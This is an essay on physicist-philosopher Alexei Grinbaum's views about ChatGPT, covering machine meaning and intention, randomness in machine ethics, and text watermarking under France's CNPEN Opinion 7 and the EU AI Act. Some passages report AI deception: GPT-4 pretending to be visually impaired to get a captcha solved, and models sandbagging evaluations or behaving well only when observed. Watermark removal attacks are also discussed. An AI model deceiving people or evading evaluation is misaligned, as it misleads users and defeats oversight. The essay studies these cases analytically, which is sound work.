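# Alexei Grinbaum's public commentary on ChatGPT and generative AI

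## Who Alexei Grinbaum is and where he has spoken about ChatGPT

Alexei Grinbaum is a physicist and philosopher at CEA-Saclay, a research centre near Paris that belongs to the French atomic and alternative energies commission (CEA). Since 2022 he has commented in public on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The best-known way to use one is ChatGPT, a chat interface that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Grinbaum asks why users see a mind in a machine that speaks, and whether such a machine can intend anything or be responsible for what it produces. He has also helped write advice to the French government on what the law should require of the makers of such machines.

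Grinbaum trained in quantum information theory, the study of how quantum systems store and transmit information. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2015 paper on the Tsirelson bound, the limit quantum theory sets on correlations between distant measurements. That year he also published a short piece that used the theory of the French thinker René Girard to explain the "uncanny valley", people's unease at robots that look almost human. His interest in the ethics of technology goes back further. His author page on Cairn.info, a platform for French journals, lists articles from as early as 2008, when he wrote about nanoscience. They include "The responsibility of calculating beings" (2017) and "Against transparency: The value of randomness in machine ethics" (2018), so he was writing about machines and responsibility about five years before ChatGPT existed.

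The fullest short biography of Alexei Grinbaum is in a lecture announcement from the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, *et le nombre s'est fait verbe* (2025). He is a senior research scientist at CEA-Saclay and chairs the CEA's Operational Digital Ethics Committee. He also sits on France's national digital ethics committee, which began in December 2019 as a pilot body, the CNPEN, and now has a permanent successor, the CCNEN. He coordinates AIOLIA, a European Union project on the ethics of AI in human cognition and behaviour, and advises the European Commission as an ethics expert.

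Grinbaum's own research within AI ethics is on watermarks, hidden patterns that a program puts into machine-generated text so that software can later recognise its origin. He studies their use in education as part of a project named OpenLLM. He also wants legislators to require watermarks, so he is advocating a technique that he knows well and has a professional stake in.

His books include *Mécanique des étreintes* (2014), *Les robots et le mal* ("Robots and evil", 2019) and *Parole de machines* ("The speech of machines", 2023).

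### Public statements since 2022

Grinbaum has spoken about language models alone, with a co-author and as a member of a committee. His dated statements include these:

- September 2022, research paper with Laurynas Adomaitis, a colleague at CEA-Saclay. Two months before the release of ChatGPT, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2022), in *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language*, asked for a hidden mark in every sufficiently long text that a machine generates. Their examples come from the models of that moment, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher. They cite *Les robots et le mal* in support of the idea that old stories already warn against blurring the line between human and machine.
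- May 2023, research paper with Adomaitis: "Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models". "Dual use" is the usual term for technology that can serve harmful ends as well as legitimate ones.
- 30 June 2023, committee opinion. The CNPEN adopted its Opinion 7, on generative AI, with Grinbaum as one of three co-rapporteurs.
- 2023, book: *Parole de machines*.
- September 2023, journal article: "Talking to machines" (Cairn.info's English title), in the French Jesuit review *Études*.
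- 27 November 2023, talk in French at the Collège des Bernardins, a Catholic cultural centre in Paris. The announcement is PhilEvents' *Et le nombre s'est fait verbe. La parole des machines* (2023).
- 15 April 2025, opening talk at a Paris colloquium on generative AI and research integrity. The organiser was Ofis, the French office for research integrity, and the programme is Ofis' *Comment l’IA générative transforme les pratiques de recherche* (2025). The slides are public: Grinbaum, in *L’IA generative et la science … avec un peu d’éthique*, went from tokens and "reasoning" models to the European rule on marking machine-made content, and closed with a passage from Heidegger on speech and responsibility.
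- 16 December 2025, lecture at the ENS, in the colloquium of its cognitive science department. The ENS put a recording online. The announcement for Grinbaum's *Et le nombre s'est fait verbe* (2025) raises the questions of whether to trust an AI system and whether talking machines change people's relation to language and to the human condition.

Some of these items reveal much more of his views than others. Slides are weak evidence of what a speaker argued. One slide from April 2025 is headed "'Ethical problems' are 'AI for science' features", which could be a thesis, a complaint or a joke. The 2022 paper sets out its reasoning in full, but it has two authors. Opinion 7 is longer and more detailed, but it has many more authors.

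### How Opinion 7 came about

Jean-Noël Barrot, then the French minister for the digital transition and telecommunications, made the request on 20 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for less than three months. Sciences Po, the Paris university for political science, had forbidden its students to use it in January. Barrot asked the committee to examine the ethical questions raised by the design, uses and social effects of such tools, and what support people would need in adopting them. The committee adopted its answer on 30 June, a little over four months later, and announced it on 5 July in a press release, CNPEN's *Systèmes d’intelligence artificielle générative* (2023). In the release, the committee remarked on the "record" time and linked it to a general sense of urgency.

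It could work that fast partly because it had already published an opinion on chatbots in 2021. Grinbaum and Adomaitis list Grinbaum as the first author when they cite that opinion. Opinion 7 applies the earlier opinion's reasoning about responsibility to language models.

CNPEN published the English edition of Opinion 7 as *Ethical Issues of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It contains 22 recommendations, ten on design and research and twelve on governance. The co-rapporteurs in charge of the report were Grinbaum, the roboticist Raja Chatila, and Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist who works on speech and emotion. Four other people belonged to the working group, and seven more contributed. The committee had 26 members. The three co-rapporteurs had already published a paper on ethics in robotics research in 2017 with Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Catherine Tessier, who both sat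 on the CNPEN in 2023.

The committee heard seven people, including two from Google and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. None of the seven was from OpenAI. The English edition dates from July 2024 and has a few later additions, such as the newer wording of ChatGPT's warning to its users, so the committee did not have all of this text in June 2023.

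Grinbaum's role as co-rapporteur is good evidence that he accepted the opinion as a whole, since someone who rejected one of its central claims would be unlikely to have helped lead the work. It is much weaker evidence that he would have chosen any given sentence, because an opinion of this kind has to be acceptable to a couple of dozen people and does not record who compromised on what.

Grinbaum's earlier writing helps to identify which ideas in Opinion 7 came from him. In a 2022 paper, he and Adomaitis wanted watermarks that could "resist adversarial attempts to blur the origin of the text", and the English edition of Opinion 7 contains the same ten words. Both texts also state that people treat a program as if it were human even when they know it is a machine, and both give medical advice as a case where this can be useful. The committee cites the paper in a footnote. Where the overlap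 is this close, it seems fair to credit the ideas to Grinbaum and Adomaitis. The same kind of comparison suggests that others contributed too. On nudging, which means steering people's choices without forbidding any of them, the committee cites one source that Grinbaum and Adomaitis had used alongside a 2023 text that Devillers co-wrote.

Omissions are harder to interpret. Grinbaum and Adomaitis had proposed a watermark made of letters placed at equal distances through the text. The CNPEN also asks for watermarks, but describes a different technique that works on the choice of tokens. Perhaps Grinbaum had changed his mind by then, or his colleagues preferred the other method; the opinion doesn't show which. Where a recommendation has no counterpart in anything he wrote alone or with Adomaitis, it is safest to attribute it only to the committee.

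### How a language model produces text

The talk at the Bernardins and the lecture at the ENS share a main title, "Et le nombre s'est fait verbe" ("And the number became word"). The title plays on the Gospel of John, where the Word becomes flesh, and it also describes a language model almost literally.

The software first cuts a text into tokens, which are often only parts of words, and assigns a number to each. One of Grinbaum's April 2025 slides showed two passages as the rows of whole numbers that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, receives. In the second passage, the sequence 17236, 43629, 15592 occurs twice, separated by 13, the number for a full stop. Anyone can see from this that the same phrase ends one sentence and begins the next, without knowing what the phrase means. A language model learns from regularities like this on an enormous scale.

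Inside the model, each number becomes a vector, a long list of coordinates. The CNPEN explains how these vectors arise with the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. During training, tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with vectors that are close together. Another mechanism, attention, adjusts the weight of each token according to the tokens around it, so "bank" can count differently next to "river" than next to "loan".

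The model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. ChatGPT produces an answer by repeating this process many times. Training sets the model's parameters, of which GPT-3 had 175 billion, so that the tokens that actually came next in the training texts receive high probabilities. Human annotators later judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

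How random the draw is depends on a setting, the "temperature". If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, these become roughly 78, 20 and 2 per cent, which makes the text more predictable. At a temperature of 2, they become about 47, 33 and 19 per cent, so unlikely tokens are chosen more often. This is one reason the same question can get different answers.

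No step in this procedure checks whether the text is true. The CNPEN illustrates this with a conversation about the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin between a user and LaMDA, a Google model. In LaMDA's first answers, Gagarin never landed on the moon. When the user asked a few questions later what he had collected in space, the answer was that he had brought back samples of moon rock. Each answer is a plausible continuation of the question before it, but they cannot both be true. Developers have since connected chatbots to search engines and other sources, which gives the model better text to continue from, but it still generates the answer one token at a time. The "reasoning" models on Grinbaum's 2025 slides, such as OpenAI's o3, generate intermediate steps before the final answer, and they generate both one token at a time.

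Grinbaum and Adomaitis held in 2022 that language models "do not operate at the semantic level" and have no understanding of what words mean. The CNPEN took the same view a year later, and much of what follows about minds and responsibility depends on it. Whether next-token prediction rules out any grasp of meaning is disputed. According to a review in La Vie des idées (2026), the philosopher Thibaut Giraud objects that a description in terms of word probabilities, though correct, misses the main thing. Researchers have found stable patterns of activity in the middle layers of these networks, between input and output, which can be read as internal representations of things in the world or of aspects of a task. If that reading is right, training only on next-token prediction can still produce a network that represents some of what the text is about. Showing that such a representation does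 or does not amount to understanding would take an argument beyond the prediction mechanism itself.

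## Why users see a mind in ChatGPT, and whether it has intentions

According to Grinbaum, a language model computes correlations between tokens, so it handles only numbers and has no access to what words mean to people. Readers supply the meaning, because they can't help understanding a sentence in their own language. They then suppose that something knew what the sentence meant and wanted to tell them, even when they know that it came from a machine.

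He argued this under his own name in *Parole de machines*. Bremme (2023) printed extracts from the book in *Le Big Bang de l'IA générative*, an issue of a magazine on media trends from the French public broadcaster France Télévisions. In the extracts, Grinbaum holds that machine-made sentences acquire meaning only in the eyes of the user, who may see an allusion or reasoning where the machine has only numerical correlations. He still calls the machine "much more than a parrot" because it builds new sentences instead of copying old ones, though it does so in a radically different way from a human being. He also argues that if what users project onto the machine has a real effect on them, it is real for them, in the mode of "as if".

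In Opinion 7, the CNPEN states more flatly that the output has only the meaning people project onto it, because only people interpret words in the real world. By contrast, Bodon (2023), in *L'interaction humain-machine à la lumière de Turing et Wittgenstein*, describes shared meaning as arising between person and machine.

Grinbaum argues that users project a mind onto ChatGPT, and that nothing inside the model amounts to meaning or intention. The first claim can't establish the second, because projection would explain users' belief in a mind whether or not there was one. People also read minds into cats and babies, which do have them. To show that users are mistaken about ChatGPT, Grinbaum needs the second claim.

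### Three projections, and manipulation without intent

The CNPEN distinguishes three things that people attribute to a language model, one of which is knowledge. A trained model appears to know a great deal, and a user with a medical question may take its fluent answer for a doctor's opinion. The committee accepts that this can help by making the dialogue easier, but it can also do harm when the answer is wrong.

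People also project emotions. A user who describes a bad week and gets a warm reply may feel that the machine cares, even while knowing it is a program. Psychologists who study anthropomorphism link it to the need for company, which pets and gods can also partly satisfy, so lonely users may be especially prone to it.

Third, users project moral qualities onto a chatbot. They find it "benevolent" or "caring", or complain that it is "lecturing" them. In the committee's view, users can even hold the machine responsible for what happened, as when someone blames the chatbot for advice that he chose to follow.

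The committee thinks that the literal meanings of words come to mind spontaneously, and that not all users have the skills to resist them. This is plausible, but the committee cites only its own 2021 opinion on chatbots when it discusses the three projections. It gives no figures for how many users project each quality, how strongly they do so, or how long they continue once they are used to the machine.

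Projection gives the output power over users. The committee calls the result manipulation, which can happen even when the designers mean no harm, because they can't predict what the system will produce or how it will affect people. A fluent, confident answer in the first person can persuade users even when it is unreliable, and can make them feel incompetent beside the machine. Because the conversation feels natural, they may disclose private matters or their employer's secrets. Someone with an existing psychological condition may take the output as advice and get worse as a result.

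"Manipulation" is a slightly odd word for this, since it normally implies a manipulator with a purpose. If annotators prefer answers that sound sure and kind, further training produces more of them, though nobody set out to make users credulous. "Unintended influence" would be more precise, with "manipulation" kept for cases such as political nudging, where someone may deploy the system for that effect.

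In the extracts that Bremme published, Grinbaum also describes a slower kind of influence. Millions of people who talk to chatbots start to imitate them, sometimes without noticing, and then talk to each other that way. He had worried about this before ChatGPT existed. In Orange's *Randomness*, a conversation with Frédéric Serval, who managed a data analysis department at LEGO, he gave text-message abbreviations as an example of people adopting a machine value, the compression of information, as their own.

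### Three claims that can come apart

Grinbaum wants readers to be able to tell a responsible agent, who can answer for what he says, from the "asemantic" speech of an AI system, to which nobody can attribute responsibility. This statement appears in *Parole de machines* and, almost word for word, in Opinion 7, so it is his own view as well as the committee's. It states or implies that the model does not understand, has no intentions, and is not a moral agent, a being that can be held responsible for what it does. Other writers have separated these three claims, although it is natural to read each as following from the one before.

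*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) critiques Delphi, a program that produced moral verdicts on short descriptions of situations. The paper treats the lack of understanding and the lack of communicative intent as two separate deficits. A system could understand without intending if it had an accurate internal picture of the world but wanted nothing. Whether a system could intend without understanding depends on what counts as an intention. A chess program, for example, pursues checkmate in some sense without any idea of what winning means to a person.

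A being can also have understanding and intentions without being a moral agent. Small children understand and intend a good deal, but adults don't hold them fully responsible. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) takes a similar position on large models. It uses the philosopher John Sullins's three conditions for a machine to be a moral agent (autonomy, intentionality and responsibility) and concludes that the models have the first two to some extent but cannot yet take moral responsibility. So Grinbaum could be right about responsibility even if he were wrong about intentions.

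*Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) contrasts the view that artificial entities can't be moral agents because they lack mental states with the "mind-less morality" of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, which doesn't require inner states. Floridi and Sanders describe agents at a high level of abstraction, by structural features that people and some machines could share. If they are right, ChatGPT's moral status would remain open even if Grinbaum established that it understands and intends nothing.

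### Gagarin, chess and understanding

The CNPEN's main example of a lack of understanding is a conversation from a 2022 paper by LaMDA's developers, in which LaMDA says that Yuri Gagarin brought back moon rock. LaMDA's first two answers correct the user's assumption that Gagarin landed on the moon, and one includes a link to a history website. The user then asks what the point is of being in space without going to the moon, and LaMDA mentions that one can collect things there. When the user asks what Gagarin collected, LaMDA mentions moon rock.

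By then the conversation contains the words "moon", "space" and "collect", so a mention of moon rock is likely to come next. A reader who assumes a single speaker with beliefs about Gagarin has to decide whether that speaker forgot, changed his mind or lied. On the committee's account, there were no such beliefs. Grinbaum made a similar point six years before Opinion 7 in a lecture, *Délivrer l'ordinateur du mal* (Grinbaum, 2017), where he described learning machines as imitating people without any internal criterion of truth.

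The example is weaker evidence than it looks, though. People also contradict themselves under leading questions, and one contradiction shows only that the system had no stable account of Gagarin's flight in that conversation. The example is also old. The leading chatbots of 2026 rarely fail on a question this easy, and many can look up the answer, although they still make confident false statements on harder ones. If the mistake about moon rocks was evidence against understanding, then the fact that such mistakes are now rare should count a little in its favour. The committee could reply that a better calculation is still only a calculation. That reply is consistent, but it implies that the error was never evidence and that the argument depends entirely on the claim about numbers.

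Thibaut Giraud argues against that claim in *La Parole aux machines* (2025). Part of his case is a chess experiment, which Anselin describes in *Robots parleurs*, where he reviews the book. Researchers studied a model that had learned from chess games recorded as sequences of moves in standard notation. They found artificial neurons whose activity varied with whether a piece stood on a particular square. This could have been a coincidence with no effect on the model's output, so they changed those neurons' values. The model's later moves were then consistent with the piece being absent. The model had apparently extracted something like a board from lists of moves, and was using it.

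The researchers based this conclusion on a specific effect they observed after changing something inside the network, not on fluent prose, so projection in Grinbaum's sense doesn't explain the result. The model still works only with numbers, as the committee insists, but the experiment suggests that some of those numbers stand for pieces on squares. Anselin also reports that researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, altered certain internal values in a model, and it then began to flatter the user or kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge.

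Chess is a favourable case for Giraud because a complete list of moves determines the position exactly, so a good enough learner can recover the board from text alone. Text doesn't determine what grief is in the same way. The committee may have something like this in mind when it denies that models grasp what words mean "for human beings", and a model's representation of a rook doesn't show whether it grasps that kind of meaning.

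Giraud's answer is functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role, regardless of what it is made of. He applies it to John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and produces sensible Chinese replies. Searle concluded that a machine could do the same without understanding. Giraud replies that any understanding belongs to the whole system of man, room and rulebook. On this view the chess experiment is a step towards understanding, because it finds a state that plays the right causal role. But the experiment can't show that functionalism is true, so someone who thinks that understanding requires a body and a life can accept all its measurements and still deny that it is a step towards understanding.

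Anselin names two philosophers who object to attributing understanding or intelligence to the machine. Michel Bitbol ties cognition to living, embodied beings and distrusts words such as "attention" and "understanding" for computational processes. Anselin regrets that Giraud doesn't explore this alternative. Éloïse Boisseau warns of a "metonymical trap", in which people attribute to the machine an intelligence that really lies in what they do with its output. Her view is the closest to Grinbaum's. It works well against anyone who infers a mind from impressive text, but less well against the chess result, where the evidence came from inside the network. Bitbol's view handles that result better, because he can accept that the board representation exists and still deny that it amounts to understanding.

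Grinbaum and Giraud agree that humans have lost their monopoly on language. Giraud opens his book with this claim, and Grinbaum had already made it in *Parole de machines*. Both also find the parrot comparison inadequate. They disagree about whether language models represent anything. The chess evidence favours Giraud on this question, so it is no longer safe to assume that a model contains nothing but correlations between tokens.

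### GPT-4's false excuse and the question of intention

In the committee's other example, a test before GPT-4's release, the model presented itself as a visually impaired person so that someone on the internet would solve a captcha for it, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The CNPEN discusses this under "emergent behaviours", abilities that smaller models lack and that surprise even the designers. It describes the result as an illusion of lying, because a lie requires an intention to deceive and, in the committee's view, there was none.

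A detail in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which the committee cites, makes the case harder. The testers had prompted the model to reason in writing. When the person asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model first generated a note that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, and then generated the claim about poor eyesight.

The statement about moon rocks and the excuse were both false and both came from a next-token predictor, but only the excuse removed an obstacle to a task, and the text just before it described it as a way to do that. The model may still have been continuing a familiar kind of story in which a robot with something to hide makes up an excuse. One conversation isn't enough to tell whether the model was simulating a schemer or pursuing a goal, and the two may not always be different.

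Since 2023 this kind of behaviour has become harder to dismiss as a curiosity. Developers now build "reasoning" models into agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Giraud discusses models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and models that follow their developers' values only when observed. Grinbaum's April 2025 slides, *L'IA generative et la science*, include the heading "Emergent trickery" a few pages after one on reasoning models and agents. The heading doesn't show whether he still considers the trickery an illusion.

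Giraud distinguishes three kinds of autonomy: autonomy of means (planning towards a given goal), autonomy of ends (choosing goals) and autonomy of values (changing one's principles). He thinks language models seem to have all three to some degree. Anselin objects that "autonomy of values" sounds too human, since Giraud also calls the models simulators, not agents, with no intentions of their own. Anselin would prefer to describe a complex statistical system that gives unpredictable results when conditions change. He concedes that the practical effects, including the dangers, may be much the same.

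Anselin's phrase "unpredictable results" seems too weak for the captcha case, because it would cover any odd output, while this one fitted the task. A modest sense of "intention" could be tested. If a model produces false excuses when they help with its task, stops when they don't, and finds another route when the first is blocked, then treating it as directed at a goal would predict its behaviour better than treating it as erratic. This would not show that it experiences wanting anything. Grinbaum himself allows the machines a minimal purpose when he writes in *Parole de machines* that they pursue the calculation and optimisation of mathematical functions.

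In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in which it described models as reckless and asked whether they had concealed anything. Such language would be projection if it recorded only how the transcripts struck a human reader. "Reckless" is more than projection if it means that a model continues a task despite evidence of harm in its input, and does so across many cases. "Concealment" requires more, roughly a difference between what the system represents and what it reports. Researchers can look for that difference in the system's intermediate text and, less easily, in its internal activity. Used in this way, the words lead to predictions that can turn out to be wrong, and nothing in Grinbaum's argument is a reason to give them up. His warning applies to the further step of blaming the model for being reckless.

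### Moral agency and the argument for randomness

The CNPEN insists that a language model never becomes a moral agent and by its very nature can't bear responsibility. It offers little argument for this beyond the claim that models lack meaning and intention. It also says that responsibility lies, and must lie, with human beings. The claim that it must do so doesn't depend on the others, since a society could have good reasons to keep people responsible even if models turned out to have intentions.

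Grinbaum had worked on the problem for years before ChatGPT, and his solution then was chance. He presented it in the 2017 lecture, in his 2018 article on randomness in machine ethics, and in *Les robots et le mal*. His argument starts with machines that become involved in human conflicts. He compares a learning machine to the informers in Philostratus's life of Apollonius, a first-century holy man. In a Roman prison, Apollonius meets a newly rich man whose accusers reasoned that wealth could finance a plot against the emperor. This may be true of rich men as a group, but it is not evidence about this particular man. A learning machine also applies statistical correlations to a particular person, and its users then mistake the correlation for a cause.

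Grinbaum turns to a story in the Talmud for a solution. Joshua's army has lost a battle because someone broke a divine prohibition, and Joshua asks God who did it. God replies, "But am I an informer?", and tells him to cast lots. The lot falls on a man named Achan, who protests and then confesses. Grinbaum concludes that drawing lots is the only procedure that is neither good nor bad. He argues that a machine knows only the words "good" and "evil", not good and evil themselves, so its designers should have it draw lots when human values conflict. He says this would free the machine from the projections of human morality.

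Grinbaum's test case is the trolley problem, a choice between two paths that would kill different numbers of people. He considers leaving the choice to chance the only ethically acceptable strategy. *Les robots et le mal* (MIAI Grenoble Alpes, 2020), the announcement of a lecture he gave in Grenoble, connects this with the death of a woman killed by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in March 2018. The aim is to keep AI from replacing people as moral agents, not to make it benevolent. In the Orange conversation he agrees that chance doesn't remove the harm; its purpose is to exclude the machine from ethical judgement.

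The cost is easy to calculate. Suppose that one path kills one person and the other kills five, and that the car takes the deadlier path with probability $p$. The expected number of deaths is

$$1 \cdot (1-p) + 5p = 1 + 4p$$

With a fair coin, the expected number of deaths is three, against one for a rule that always spares the larger group. Designers could make $p$ smaller, but then they would be ranking the outcomes again, which Grinbaum wanted to avoid. He defends his approach by arguing that no fixed rule is ethically flawless, because any rule puts numbers on values that people refuse to rank. That may be so, but it doesn't follow that all the rules are equally bad, and many people would be reluctant to accept two additional expected deaths to keep the car out of moral judgement.

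Serval also pointed out that computers normally produce pseudo-random numbers, which follow from a fixed calculation. Grinbaum replied that apparent randomness is enough if users think the choice is random, though the computer scientist Serge Abiteboul had told him that only irreducible randomness, such as that from a quantum generator, would do. Serval wondered whether people would then need faith in a machine that only appears to draw lots. Grinbaum preferred the word "trust", and admitted that the French public tends to find random draws for university places unfair. *Just Randomness?*, a Real Life essay on random police stops and airport searches, argues more generally that making algorithms harder to explain doesn't make them fairer. If users can't tell a real lottery from a hidden rule, a developer could present a biased rule as chance.

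Grinbaum's later writing is also in tension with his 2017 view of randomness as a way for machines to escape anthropomorphism. In *Parole de machines* he observes that ChatGPT uses enough chance to vary its answers but too little to make them incomprehensible, and that this moderate dose best imitates human free will. Randomness in a chatbot therefore encourages the projection it was meant to prevent. The two views are compatible if what matters is whether people can see that a choice is random. They can see this when someone rolls dice, but a chatbot's random choice among tokens appears as a sentence, which the reader takes for a decision.

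Even if a visible lottery decided the outcome, the people who chose to use it, decided which cases it would cover and set the odds could still be asked to justify what they did.

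## What he and the committee want the law to require

In 2022, Grinbaum and Adomaitis called for a watermark in every sufficiently long machine-generated text. One of their reasons was that if only people can be responsible for a text, readers need a way to find out whether a person wrote it. The only rule they found at the time required companies to tell customers when they were talking to a commercial chatbot. That notice is lost when someone copies the chatbot's answer into an essay, but a watermark in the wording is copied with it.

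### The ethical argument and the letter code

Grinbaum and Adomaitis start with accountability. A journalist has to answer for an article, and a teacher can judge from an essay how well a student thinks. They say text from a language model provides neither accountability nor evidence of thinking because, in their view, the model understands nothing. They illustrate projection with a man called Joshua, who talks to a chatbot that imitates his dead girlfriend and tells him it is really her. They also argue that a law against machine-made propaganda is hard to apply if nobody can tell the propaganda from what citizens write themselves.

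They also retell a medieval legend in which the prophet Jeremiah builds a golem that can speak. The golem warns him that people will no longer know whether God or Jeremiah made those they meet in the street, and advises him to unmake it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that confusion could lead people to abandon the technology, so marking machine text would protect the technology too.

Accountability is the strongest of these arguments. Joshua knew that his girlfriend had died, and the chatbot still affected him, so a hidden watermark would have done little for him. They admit that a watermark alone won't stop chatbots from manipulating emotions.

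They wanted a mark that readers wouldn't notice but could find with a little effort, and that would survive attempts to edit it out. Each existing method failed at least one of these tests. Only someone with the secret key could read a mark hidden in a statistical pattern. Replacing common adjectives with rare ones would be easier to explain to a court, but it spoils the style. Copy-editors would remove a mark made of unusual spellings.

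Grinbaum and Adomaitis take their own scheme from the "Bible code". In 1994 a group of researchers reported that letters at equal intervals in the Hebrew text of Genesis encoded the birth and death dates of famous rabbis. Critics found equally "significant" patterns in *War and Peace*. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept that the code was an illusion, but propose that developers put a real one in generated text. A text from GPT-3 could repeat the letters G, P and T at intervals of 256, or have an "o" every 64 characters, and anyone could check by counting.

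The code has to repeat because a single "GPT" can appear by chance. At ordinary English letter frequencies, one with this spacing begins at about one letter in 30,000, so a long novel would contain several. An "o" at all 31 marked places in a 2,000-character text would be practically impossible by accident. But adding one word near the beginning shifts every later letter, and a few such edits break up the pattern. Anyone who can read the code without a key can also delete it or insert it into someone else's work. Grinbaum and Adomaitis expected language models to write easily under this constraint, but they did not test it.

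### Counting green tokens

Four months later, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a statistical mark. Before the model chooses each token, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into a "green" share $g$ and a "red" remainder. The software raises the scores of the green tokens a little and then draws as usual. A detector with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. If $G$ of the $T$ tokens are green, the test is

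$$z = \frac{G - gT}{\sqrt{Tg(1-g)}}$$

A 200-token passage with $g = 0.5$ should have about 100 green tokens if it has no watermark, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If 140 are green, $z$ is $40/7.1$, or about 5.7. A result this high would occur by chance in roughly one in a hundred million unmarked passages.

A stronger push towards green tokens makes short texts easier to detect, but it can also distort them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured this distortion by using a larger model to calculate how improbable the text was. Other schemes leave the probabilities alone and change only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a model choosing between "overcast" and "grey" to describe the weather. With the watermark, the key and the preceding words settle the choice instead of the usual random number. Claude uses a version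 of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and Google has used in Gemini since 2024.

Every watermarking method of this kind needs more than one plausible next word to choose from. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits, so the method cannot mark that word. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) points out that this could be unfair, because detection rates could differ between groups of people who need more or less predictable text.

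### Robustness and a common detector

In Opinion 7, the CNPEN asked designers to build watermarks into foundation models, and legislators to make this compulsory. It wanted the marks to be hard to remove and interoperable, meaning that checking software should work whichever system produced the text. The committee admitted that these two goals are difficult to reconcile and left it to researchers to find a balance.

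Editing weakens a mark faster than one might expect. Suppose someone replaces a random quarter of the 200 tokens in the example. If a token's colour depends only on the token before it, the evidence survives where both are intact, which happens with probability $0.75^2$, or about 0.56. The expected $z$ falls from 5.7 to 3.2. If the colour depends on the four tokens before it, the probability is $0.75^5$, or about 0.24, and the expected $z$ falls to 1.3. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked texts needs a $z$ of about 2.3. But the longer context makes the lists harder for an attacker to reconstruct.

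Interoperability fails because most detectors count tokens, and developers cut text into tokens differently. In *ByteMark*, Wang and Li (2026) show that the word "watermark" is one token for the model Qwen2.5, two for Pythia ("waterm" and "ark") and three for TinyLlama. When they gave a detector the wrong tokeniser, it lost most of the signal. They propose defining the mark on bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so that one detector can check text from every participating model.

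They introduce the idea with LetterMark, a toy version that closely resembles Grinbaum's letter code. Both put the mark in letters, which anyone can read off the page. In LetterMark, however, a key and the last few letters determine which letters are green next, so an inserted word disturbs only the letters just after it. The disadvantage is that all providers have to share a secret key. Anyone who obtained it could adjust a text until the detector no longer found the mark, or add the mark to human-written text.

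*Watermarking* (2026) proposes a more modest form of interoperability: a directory of detectors with common formats and signed results, without claiming that one provider's score means the same as another's. It also concludes that no text watermark can detect all artificial content or resist every attacker who adapts. The directory seems the more realistic goal for now. A teacher would not have to guess which company to ask, but would still need access to every detector.

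### The marking duty and its results so far

The AI Act now contains the duty that Grinbaum and the committee wanted. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, providers of generative systems have had to mark their output in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. The Act exempts AI that only assists with standard editing. Marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) objects that a provider can't tell from the regulation alone whether a given watermark meets these criteria.

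The committee had addressed designers of foundation models, but the legal duty applies to providers of finished systems. Model developers can still sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

The first results are mixed. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80 per cent of 200-token passages when tuned for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but 17 per cent after someone changes a quarter of the words. At that false-positive rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 100. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes the technology as early, with significant limitations.

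The design of a watermark affects how much editing it can withstand. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analysed OpenAI's textGrain scheme. They assumed that a fraction of about $n^{-p}$ of the positions in an $n$-token text keep the mark after editing, and that the model's uncertainty about each token shrinks as $n^{-q}$. In long texts, textGrain is detectable when $p + q < 1/2$, whereas the older Gumbel-max scheme is detectable under the weaker condition $2p + q < 1$. With $q = 0.2$ and 10,000 tokens, and ignoring constants, about 6 per cent of positions would have to keep the mark for textGrain to be detectable, compared with about 2.5 per cent for Gumbel-max.

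Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. The watermark affected the quality of prose no more than changing the random seed did. In computer code, detection was close to chance. Earlier research they review found that such watermarks mostly survive light edits but that paraphrasing removes them. They could not test the versions that companies use, and they regard this lack of outside verification as the main failure of governance.

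An audit of Claude shows how hard it is to verify a watermark without the key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) applied a published test to a model that Anthropic says is watermarked and found nothing in ten configurations. A redesigned test found a pattern that was absent from two related models without the watermark. But the watermarked model had refused 44 per cent of the requests, unevenly across the conditions, so the result was inconclusive under the audit's rules. After Anthropic added watermarks to the related models, one showed a similar pattern, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation.

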